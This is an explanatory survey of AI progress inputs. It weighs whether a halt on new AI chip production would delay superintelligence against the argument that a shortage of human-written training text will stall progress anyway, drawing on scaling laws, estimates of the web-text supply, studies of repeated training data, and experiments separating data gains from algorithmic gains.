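# Would a halt on new hardware delay superintelligence, and is human-written training data the missing ingredient?

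## The two claims and what they assume

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chips, data, and methods for using both to train capable models. Researchers disagree about which of these is scarcest. Some want governments to stop the production of AI chips to delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Stopping production would do little if something else were limiting progress, such as a shortage of human-written text. People who take that possibility seriously make two claims. The first is that progress toward superintelligence will stall without new text from people. The second, which they infer from the first, is that a halt on new chips would hardly change when superintelligence arrives.

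### How developers build a model

A modern language model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the network text split into small pieces called tokens, have it predict each next token, and adjust the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Developers track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

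The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters toward whatever earned a high score. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check such as a software test. Rewards from automatic checks are called verifiable rewards. The tasks are set in environments, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares to video games, because the model can play an enormous number of rounds and find out what scores. People still do much of the work of building environments. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*,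 relays one supplier's account that each environment takes one engineer about a week and repairs one observed failure.

Chips determine how much of all this a developer can do. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which grows with the size of the network and the number of training tokens. Laboratories also need chips to serve customers and for research compute, which covers generating data and running experiments. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiments matter so much because researchers have ideas but cannot find out which ones work without chips to run the tests.

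Methods include the design of the network, the training procedure and the selection of data. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute. The name may be misleading, since most of this progress might come from better data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some methods help mainly in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might make a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient, and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Developers who could not enlarge their training runs would miss most of the benefit of these scale-dependent methods.

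### What a hardware halt stops

A hardware halt stops the production or installation of new AI chips while existing ones keep running. Knaan Harpaz's *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) proposes a halt much like this. Factories would stop making and selling accelerators for training clusters, governments would enforce the ban through export controls on chipmaking equipment, and cloud services would keep using the hardware they have.

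In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) goes further. He wants factories to replace training chips with chips that can only run approved models, and he thinks governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing training chips. Governing existing chips is a separate task from stopping new production, which means watching a small number of suppliers. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also treats the two separately. A moratorium on data centers differs from a halt on production because it blocks construction in one place while chip factories keep supplying sites elsewhere. A cap on training runs limits the compute used for any single model but doesn't limit chip production.

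A halt would freeze the stock of chips, but those chips would still perform the same number of operations every month for as long as they last. Individual training runs could keep growing for a while. A laboratory that gives a tenth of its chips to its largest run for three months could in principle give all of them to one run for a year, putting forty times as much compute into a single model. After that it would have no slack left, and the plateau that Knaan Harpaz expects would set in.

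Whether a plateau in chips causes a plateau in capability depends on what else is still improving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year new chips quadruple the compute behind the best model and better methods make each operation worth four times as much. A capability that needs 256 times today's level is then two years away, since 16 × 16 = 256. If chips are frozen but methods keep improving at the same rate, it is four years away. If the freeze also slows research, so that methods only double the value of each operation each year, it is eight years away. In both cases the halt slows progress and delays the capability but does not stop it. The capability would stay out of reach only if methods stopped improving altogether. A one-off interruption would also cause a delay, but progress would then resume at its earlier rate. Many writers do not say whether they mean a slower rate,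 a full stop or a one-off delay, and saying so would make much of the dispute over data and chips clearer.

### The argument from data

In its full form the argument runs as follows.

1. Models get their abilities from what people have written.
2. Developers have nearly used up the human corpus, the stock of text, code and other records that people have made and that is fit for training.
3. Synthetic data, which models produce themselves, cannot replace it.
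4. Neither more chips nor better methods make up for the lack.

Therefore, progress stalls unless someone creates new training data. A hardware halt changes little, because models trained on the extra chips would have had nothing new to learn from.

Hardly anyone defends every step of the argument. Will DePue makes the first two in *A Stargate for Data* (2026). DePue calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy" to AI, estimates that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, and observes that AI systems underperform mostly in areas where the web has little relevant material.

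The journalist Timothy Lee gave an early and careful version of the argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in November 2023. He began with how much text language models need. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, but Chinchilla performed better after training on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Lee then turned from data to knowledge. He argued that a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she knows. He suspected that AI systems' "performance will start to plateau around human-level performance" on many tasks for the same reason. Knowledge beyond that point, he argued, has to come from trial and error in the world, as when Edison tried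 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. More chips would not help much, in his view, because knowledge, unlike computing power, is not fungible.

Lee's version does not need premise 2. He expected models that could learn more from fewer documents, and conceded that the shortage of training data "could prove illusory". His argument depends mainly on premises 1 and 4, and on those his own analogy supports a slowdown better than a stall. In his analogy, the student who has read everything goes on to make discoveries, only more slowly than she absorbed those of Newton and Einstein. Lee also thought it entirely possible that AI would eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks.

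*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (Dearnaley, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument ("foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff in AI ability). It describes a pretrained model as a simulator of the people who wrote its training text. A larger model simulates them more accurately, but a perfect imitation of an average person is still average. Using IQ as a loose scale, Roger Dearnaley noted that the training text contains "absolutely no text generated by humans with an IQ of ~1000", and guessed that a model might extrapolate from the writing of clever people to about 240. To get further, those simulated minds would have to write a new internet for the next model to learn from. If a mind 2.4 times as capable takes 2.4 times as much compute to run, and its successor needs 2.4 times as much text, then producing that text takes 2.4 × 2.4, or nearly six, times as much compute as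 simulating the first internet. In general, each k-fold step in capability takes k² times as much compute as the one before.

The argument is that the cost rises, and the exponent depends on Dearnaley's assumption that cost grows in proportion to IQ, which he called generous. He soon conceded more in a postscript. In mathematics, simulated physical environments and perhaps programming, a computer can check answers quickly and cheaply, so machine-made data might be enough to train a model far past human level. He doubted that this would extend to most of science.

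Two more recent posts on the forum LessWrong make the same point. *Human, all too human* grants that teaching AI everything people know might produce human-level ability, but argues that superintelligence requires learning what people do not know. *Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* warns against extending recent trend lines, because the smooth curve of past progress, like Moore's law for chips, is made up of several S-shaped curves that each level off.

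Reed has made the strongest recent case for premises 3 and 4. He argues that for most valuable tasks, the training data contains commentary on the task but no record of anyone doing it, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from chess journalism. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. A method that learns more from each example does not help, he says, "if the sum of relevant data is 0". He thinks simulation also fails, because an AI cannot grade itself on a task it does not yet understand, and because some of the facts, such as what customers will want, do not exist until a market produces them. He thinks superintelligence will have to wait for AI companies to put their models to work throughout the economy and collect the results.

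The second half of the conclusion, that a hardware halt changes little, needs stronger premises than these writers mostly offer. If synthetic data cannot replace human text no matter how many resources go into it, extra chips are idle. If it can, but only with a lot of resources, those resources are mostly chip time, and a halt would slow laboratories more than before. Generating data already takes a substantial share of the companies' compute, around 20 percent according to guesses reported by Transformer. Weakening premise 3 therefore makes the argument from data a reason to think that chips matter.

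### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can refer to different shortages, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, a division he credits to the researcher Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means the developer needs more of the same kind of data, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia. A shortage of quality means the developer has examples of a skill but wants better ones, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems instead of ordinary homework. A shortage of coverage means the skill is missing from the data. For example, a laboratory may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no recordings of an analyst building one.

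DePue's figure of 300 trillion tokens concerns quantity, though his remark about private and non-digitized data concerns coverage. Dearnaley's point about missing geniuses concerns quality, and Reed's argument is almost entirely about coverage. A laboratory could therefore solve the quantity problem completely, for example by learning to reuse old text many times, without addressing the coverage problem Reed describes.

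### The rival views

Those who think chips are the limit argue that more training compute still makes models better, that the experiments used to find better methods also need chips, and that some of those methods work well only at a scale that a frozen stock of chips would put out of reach. They conclude that a halt would slow progress through both smaller training runs and slower research. Knaan Harpaz calls hardware "currently a binding constraint", and Tadepalli's account of research suggests the same. The view assumes that data will not run short first and that research needs a growing supply of chip time, though a steady supply might be enough.

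Davidson holds that better methods would be enough. He defines software progress as getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so it can continue without larger datasets. It might also continue on a fixed stock of chips if AI systems took over the research and each generation sped up the next, a feedback loop known as a software intelligence explosion. People learn from far less data than today's models, which shows that more efficient learning is possible, and reinforcement learning already produces some training data of better than human quality. By his account, the limited supply of good internet text held progress back somewhat in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. He expects data shortages to slow progress further but not stop it. He is less sure about chips, writing that a fixed stock "could very plausibly block" the feedback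 loop if much past progress came from improvements that depend on scale. Knaan Harpaz concedes that a halt becomes irrelevant if better training methods let people build dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

Davidson's view and the argument from data agree that a hardware halt might achieve little, but for opposite reasons. Davidson's view implies that progress would continue despite the halt, while the argument from data implies that it would have stalled anyway. A government hoping to buy time with a halt would find the argument from data reassuring and Davidson's view a serious warning. All three views can also be right, at different dates or for different skills, since chips may be the limit in programming while data is the limit in running a factory. Transformer's survey of the dispute over data finds that the two camps disagree mostly about timing, which could be within months of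 AI taking over its own research, or after five years, 20 years or longer.

### Which evidence tests which premise

No single study tests the whole argument. For example, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired model recipes from different years with data collections from different years to see which had improved results more. Data accounted for a large share of the improvement, which supports premise 1. But the newer collections came from broader scraping and better filtering, so the result also suggests that developers can enlarge the usable supply without anyone writing more, which weakens premise 2.

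| Kind of evidence | What it tests | What would count against the argument from data |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations of the text supply and of how much data larger models need | Premise 2, and premise 4 as it concerns chips | Plenty of usable text left, or large gains from rereading old text |
| Experiments that vary data and algorithms separately | Premise 1, and premise 4 as it concerns methods | Large gains from new algorithms on unchanged data |
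| Training on model-written text | Premise 3 | Models that do as well on synthetic text as on new human text |
| Self-play and automatically checked answers | Premises 1 and 3 | Systems that pass human level without human examples |
| Laboratories' own measurements | Premise 4, and whether a stall has begun | Steady or faster progress as fresh text runs short |
| Economic models of research on a fixed stock of chips | Davidson's view that methods suffice | Research that keeps its pace without new chips or new text |
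| Experience with chip restrictions | The view that chips are the limit | Laboratories that fall behind for lack of chips while they have the same text |
| Comparisons with human learning | Premise 4 as it concerns methods, and Reed's point about missing data | Learning methods that need only a few real examples of a new task |

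## Calculations from scaling laws and the supply of human text

Researchers have estimated how much text a training run of a given size needs and how much human text exists, which partly answers whether developers have nearly used it up. Together, the estimates suggest that there is enough for runs of today's size, but that there would not be enough after several more years of growth in chips.

### How much text a training run needs

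The standard formula comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more text. They described the final pretraining loss, L, as

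L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the additional loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the additional loss from training on a limited amount of text. The team fitted the five constants to its results. Returns diminish in both terms: with an α of 0.34, doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the size term.

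Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger network must train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss is lowest when parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion as compute increases. With a hundred times as much compute, the best network is therefore ten times as large and trains on ten times as much text, so the text needed grows only with the square root of compute. They tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60 percent.

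Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors of a published scatter plot and fitted the formula again.

| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 and its two other estimation methods also gave about 20. The DeepMind team confirmed that the discrepancy arose because its fitting program averaged errors instead of summing them, and so stopped too early. The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. Some of the constants are still uncertain (the standard error on B is 1,293), but the ratio is less so. *Evaluating the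 Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio hardly changes with compute as long as α and β are nearly equal.

### How much text exists

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the searchable web holds 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They used Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the searchable web. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. The estimate allows for the uncertainty in each of these figures.

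Much of that text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could train on 10 to 40 percent of the deduplicated text without losing much performance. They then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. Epoch AI's summary gives an "effective" supply of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure already includes the benefit of repetition, so the amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens, and adding the benefit to the 300 trillion would count it twice.

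To estimate when demand for human-written text would exceed supply, Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of training sets in two ways and weighted them equally. One projection continued the historical growth of about 2.4 times a year, and the other used forecasts of compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The median estimate is 2028, and most of the range falls between 2026 and 2032.

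Researchers still relied on this estimate in 2026. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides a partial check on it. The paper used a collection of everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had gathered before 2023, which came to 240 trillion tokens, including duplicates. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated 130 trillion for Common Crawl, with an upper limit of 260 trillion, so their figure may be somewhat low.

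Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging services, which lie outside the searchable web, hold around a quadrillion tokens each. Using all of this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, and would gravely violate privacy. They also calculated that paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, about as much as Common Crawl holds, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They doubted that this would ever be economical for general pretraining.

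### What frozen and growing chips imply

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. A run of 10^26 operations then has about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that, according to Kaplan. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for the largest pretraining runs, which would mean 41 trillion tokens. Both token counts are well below the low end of the range for the supply of human text.

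At 6 × 10^27 operations, the same rule gives 7 trillion parameters and about 140 trillion tokens, more than all the good distinct text. Using the full effective supply of 300 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^28 operations. Because the compute required grows with the square of the amount of text, the tenfold uncertainty about the supply becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about compute, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 operations. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites figures that put the growth of pretraining compute at about fourfold a year and that of web text at about 3 percent. At that pace, a laboratory that starts from 10^26 operations would exhaust the supply in about four years, with a range of two and a half to six years.

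A hardware halt would stop this growth. If a laboratory used up all the slack in its existing chips, the fortyfold increase described earlier, it would go from 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 operations and need about 115 trillion tokens. After that, its demand would stay level, so a halt would make a shortage in the quantity of text less likely. But there is probably enough text for runs of up to about 3 × 10^28 operations, and a halt would prevent the larger runs in that range. This counts against the claim that a halt would change little.

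Beyond that point, extra chips would still help, but less. With the refitted constants, the loss of the 10^26 run is 0.063 above the minimum, E. Ten times the compute reduces this excess to 0.042 if the text grows along with the network. If the laboratory has no new text and puts all the extra compute into a larger network, the excess falls to 0.044, which is almost nine-tenths of the improvement it would get with more text. That network would train on two tokens per parameter, roughly GPT-3's ratio. The returns eventually run out because enlarging the network doesn't reduce the text term, which is 0.029 at 18 trillion tokens. On this formula, a fixed corpus leads to a plateau, but laboratories would reach it gradually and after a good deal more progress.

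### Smaller models on more text

Laboratories often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-token ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. It does not account for the cost of running the finished model. Smaller models cost less to run, so a developer may prefer to "overtrain" one on extra text. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Mohri and colleagues use 600 in one of their projections, following the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

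This makes a large difference to the demand for text:

| Training compute (operations) | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter | 600 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 6 × 10^27 | 140 trillion | 320 trillion | 770 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 910 trillion | 2,200 trillion |

A training run of 10^26 operations at 600 tokens per parameter needs about as much text as the whole supply of distinct text. Villalobos and colleagues considered a ratio of 100 reasonable for frontier models, and found that the shortage would then arrive a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 operations. They also observed that developers overtrain their largest models least. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at nearly a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio, but the 70-billion-parameter version at only ten times.

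Overtraining uses more text, so it weakens the conclusion that laboratories would have plenty of text if the supply of chips were frozen. A halt might even encourage overtraining, since chips that serve customers could not also be used for research, and laboratories would want models that need little compute to run. But a laboratory with 10^26 operations and too little text could instead train a network five times as large on a fifth of the text. The formula predicts that this model would be better, though it would need about five times as much compute to produce each word. At today's compute, then, a laboratory that overtrains would run short of text only because it lacked the chips to serve a larger model to its customers.

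### Reading the same text again

The supply estimate assumes that training on the same text repeatedly multiplies the effective supply by three to five. This assumption is based on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which describes about 400 models trained on limited amounts of text, some for as many as 1,500 passes. Up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as training on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass on 178 billion unique tokens.

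They extended the Chinchilla formula by replacing D with an effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that the team estimated at about 15. With that value, four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. In this formula extra passes can be useless but never harmful, although some of the team's models got worse after too many.

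Later experiments show that rereading a small corpus too often harms a model. The model memorizes the corpus and becomes worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the loss on new text was lowest at the 16th of 100 passes and then rose. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) places the turning point between 9 and 14 passes, and earlier for larger models.

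Chai and Xiong (2026) give the most detailed measurements in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They found that a token is worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one on the second pass. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. They lose value faster when there is less distinct text per parameter, so the best number of passes over the same corpus is lower for larger models. With a billion distinct tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

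Chai and Xiong also predicted what happens as a developer spends increasing compute on one fixed corpus. With half a billion distinct tokens, the loss was lowest for a network of 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the corpus. Beyond that, enlarging the network or adding passes raised the loss. This is the best experimental support for the idea that extra chips are of no use without new text, but it applies only to the one training recipe they used.

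Kim and colleagues asked how good a model they could make from only 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. The usual recipe overfitted, as in the other experiments, so they increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training and makes memorization harder, to as much as 30 times its usual value. The loss then kept falling as the network grew, up to the largest they trained, which had 140 times as many parameters for its text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. The best loss with the usual recipe was 3.75. They extrapolated that the loss would approach 3.43 with stronger weight decay and 3.17 with averaging as well. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17.

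Part of that gain is extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best group actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. Another test further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2 percent for ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. The finished system need not be large either, since a single small model trained partly on text generated by a group of eight kept 83 percent of the group's advantage.

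These methods need less text but more compute. For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives one network of 10 million parameters, trained for one pass. Training five networks of 1.4 billion parameters for many passes each takes thousands of times as much compute. If the results hold at larger scales, a laboratory that is short of text has more use for extra chips, and a halt would hurt it more. Whether they will hold is very uncertain, because Kim and colleagues tested their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens, less than a fifty-thousandth of the supply of distinct text, and Chai and Xiong's experiments were about as small.

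A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could still reduce overfitting, because some remedies need little extra compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay alone reduced overfitting by about 70 percent. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on repeated text works best with smaller batches and more frequent updates to the model. Small batches are harder to spread across many chips, so when text is scarce, running the same chips for longer can be better than adding more.

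### How chips enlarge the supply

The supply estimate also assumes that most web text is not worth using. Mohri and colleagues found that whether it is worth using depends on compute. From a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, they made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. They then trained models of different sizes for many passes on the full sample and on each filtered version. The smallest models did worst when trained on the unfiltered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with it than with any filtered version. Even adding web pages with their words in random order helped these larger models, perhaps because words like "France" and "Paris" still appear together on a scrambled page.

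Larger samples required more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670 million tokens, three passes over a sample of 2 billion and ten over a sample of 10 billion. Projecting this trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at about 10^30 operations, 2,000 times as many as the largest current runs use. The projection goes far beyond the experiments, which used at most 10 billion tokens. But if it is even roughly right, the supply of usable text grows with the stock of chips. Under a halt, laboratories would have to keep filtering, but they would still have enough text because their training runs would not grow.

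### From loss to ability

All of these calculations concern how well a model predicts text that people wrote. Going from 10^26 to 6 × 10^27 operations lowers the predicted loss from 1.88 to 1.85, a drop of less than 2 percent. The formula can't tell us whether a drop of that size would separate a competent mathematician from a brilliant one. Even the loss is uncertain at this scale, because 10^26 operations is more than 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates. The formula's constants are also specific to a particular collection of text, and Patel and Han's comparison of older and newer collections suggests that better filtering changes them.

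The formula also can't be used to determine whether imitation of people stops at human level. A model that reached the minimum loss would predict human writing as well as anything could. This would not confirm Dearnaley's view that a perfect simulator of people is no cleverer than they are, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Chemists writing a paper read their result off an instrument, while a model that predicts the number before seeing it has to know some chemistry that the chemists did not know until they ran the experiment. The loss is an average over all kinds of writing, so it doesn't show how much of this ability a model could learn from text.

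If the web contains almost no records of people doing a certain job, the text used to measure the average loss contains almost none either, so a model can achieve a very low loss without being able to do the job. A low loss is therefore not evidence against Reed's point about missing records. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which can supply some of the missing experience. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to get around the shortage of text through synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning. They also thought that AI models would probably have to learn from the real world at some point to know more about it than people do.

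## Experiments that separate better data from better algorithms

Algorithmic progress would continue under a hardware halt, because labs could keep improving their methods on the chips they already have. How long it would last depends on its source. If most of it comes from choosing better text out of a finite supply, it could dwindle even without a halt. If it comes from methods that help mainly in ever larger training runs, a halt would slow it directly.

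In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge notes that the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same design and training setup. Millidge credits the improvement almost entirely to larger and better-targeted training data. Millidge also suggests holding compute fixed and training an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data, to see how much of the gain comes from the recipe and how much from the data.

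### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Patel and Han ran a fuller version of that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (the network design and training procedure) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick pages likely to improve a model.

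They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, and looked for the best network size in each case. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, because pretraining loss can't be compared between models trained on different kinds of text. They then converted differences in score into differences in compute. For example, if a new collection lets a model reach the same score with half the compute, the gain is twofold.

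At 10^19 operations, six years of better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The effects on test scores were largely independent, since a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and another for the data explained 88 percent of the variance. New recipes therefore did not generally need new data to work. But changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

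The smaller figure still counts against premise 4, that better methods cannot make up for a lack of text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a recipe that needs 3.7 times less compute for a given score also needs about half as much text.

Patel and Han doubt that their ratio of data gains to recipe gains holds for large models. Their largest runs used a ten-millionth of the compute of a run of 10^26 operations. A small network has little spare capacity, so its text must be chosen carefully, while Mohri and colleagues found that a large one can also learn from poor text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence from an earlier comparison of web collections, which used runs of 10^20 to 10^22 operations. Most of the older collections were within a factor of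 three of one another in efficiency, although the researchers who ran the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes biomedical papers, patents and legal opinions, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such material helps little with general multiple-choice questions, and they expect tests of coding or problem solving to give very different numbers.

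They also think that compute efficiency leaves out the main contribution of model research, which was to make large runs possible. As networks and chip clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down drastically. Researchers have spent much of their effort on preventing these problems, and experiments with small models measure almost none of the benefit.

### Whether better data needs new writing

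Most of the collections in the experiment are different selections from Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain came largely from better use of existing text. Choosing among a fixed set of pages can only yield so much improvement. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They write that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data adds little, but that they have no active reason to expect this.

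Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discussed the same question with Patel in the interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). He called the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later filtered collection, an algorithmic improvement "of the sort that you can study with some GPUs". He attributed most of the improvement in pretraining data to research on which text works best and to laborious filtering, and very little to paying experts to write. He also thought the growth of the internet mattered much less than better curation.

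Greenblatt also pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do much of this work by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Data progress might speed up a great deal once AI systems take over the research. But those comparisons need research compute, so a halt would limit how many of them laboratories could run.

This is a better answer to the worry about pretraining text than to Reed's point about tasks nobody has recorded, since filtering cannot find records that do not exist. Beren Millidge gives more weight to data that companies pay experts to make, and notes that two data-labeling firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of around a billion dollars. The experiment left out expert-written data and reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much that spending matters.

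### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues studied the other possibility, that most of the gains come from methods whose benefit depends on scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained versions of each in many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text and measured how far the loss was above its estimated minimum.

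Each tenfold increase in compute reduced this excess loss by about 19 percent for the transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM, so the transformer's lead widened as compute grew. To get within 3.4 of the minimum, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Reaching the second level took an LSTM about a hundred times as much compute as reaching the first. A laboratory limited to the smaller amount of compute would therefore have gained about eightfold in efficiency by switching to the transformer, while one with a hundred times as much compute would have gained 29-fold.

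Most other improvements were small, and their value hardly changed with scale. Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, including a new way of encoding word positions and a new activation function. The separate gains from these changes multiply to 3.55-fold, but the four changes together gave only a 1.33-fold improvement.

The exception was a change in how developers divide compute between network size and text. Under a rule published in 2020, most additional compute was supposed to go into larger networks. The Chinchilla rule replaced it in 2022. The older rule becomes less efficient as scale increases, so the benefit of correcting it grows.

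Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated their results to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations. They estimated that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else they counted for 2.6. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. At the scale of their small experiments, they put the total gain below a hundredfold, even after including other researchers' estimates of the gains from better data.

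The total is very uncertain. Varying the gap between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25 percent gives totals from 485 to 35,860, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured progress throughout this range.

The share might even be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The estimated gain is sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other.

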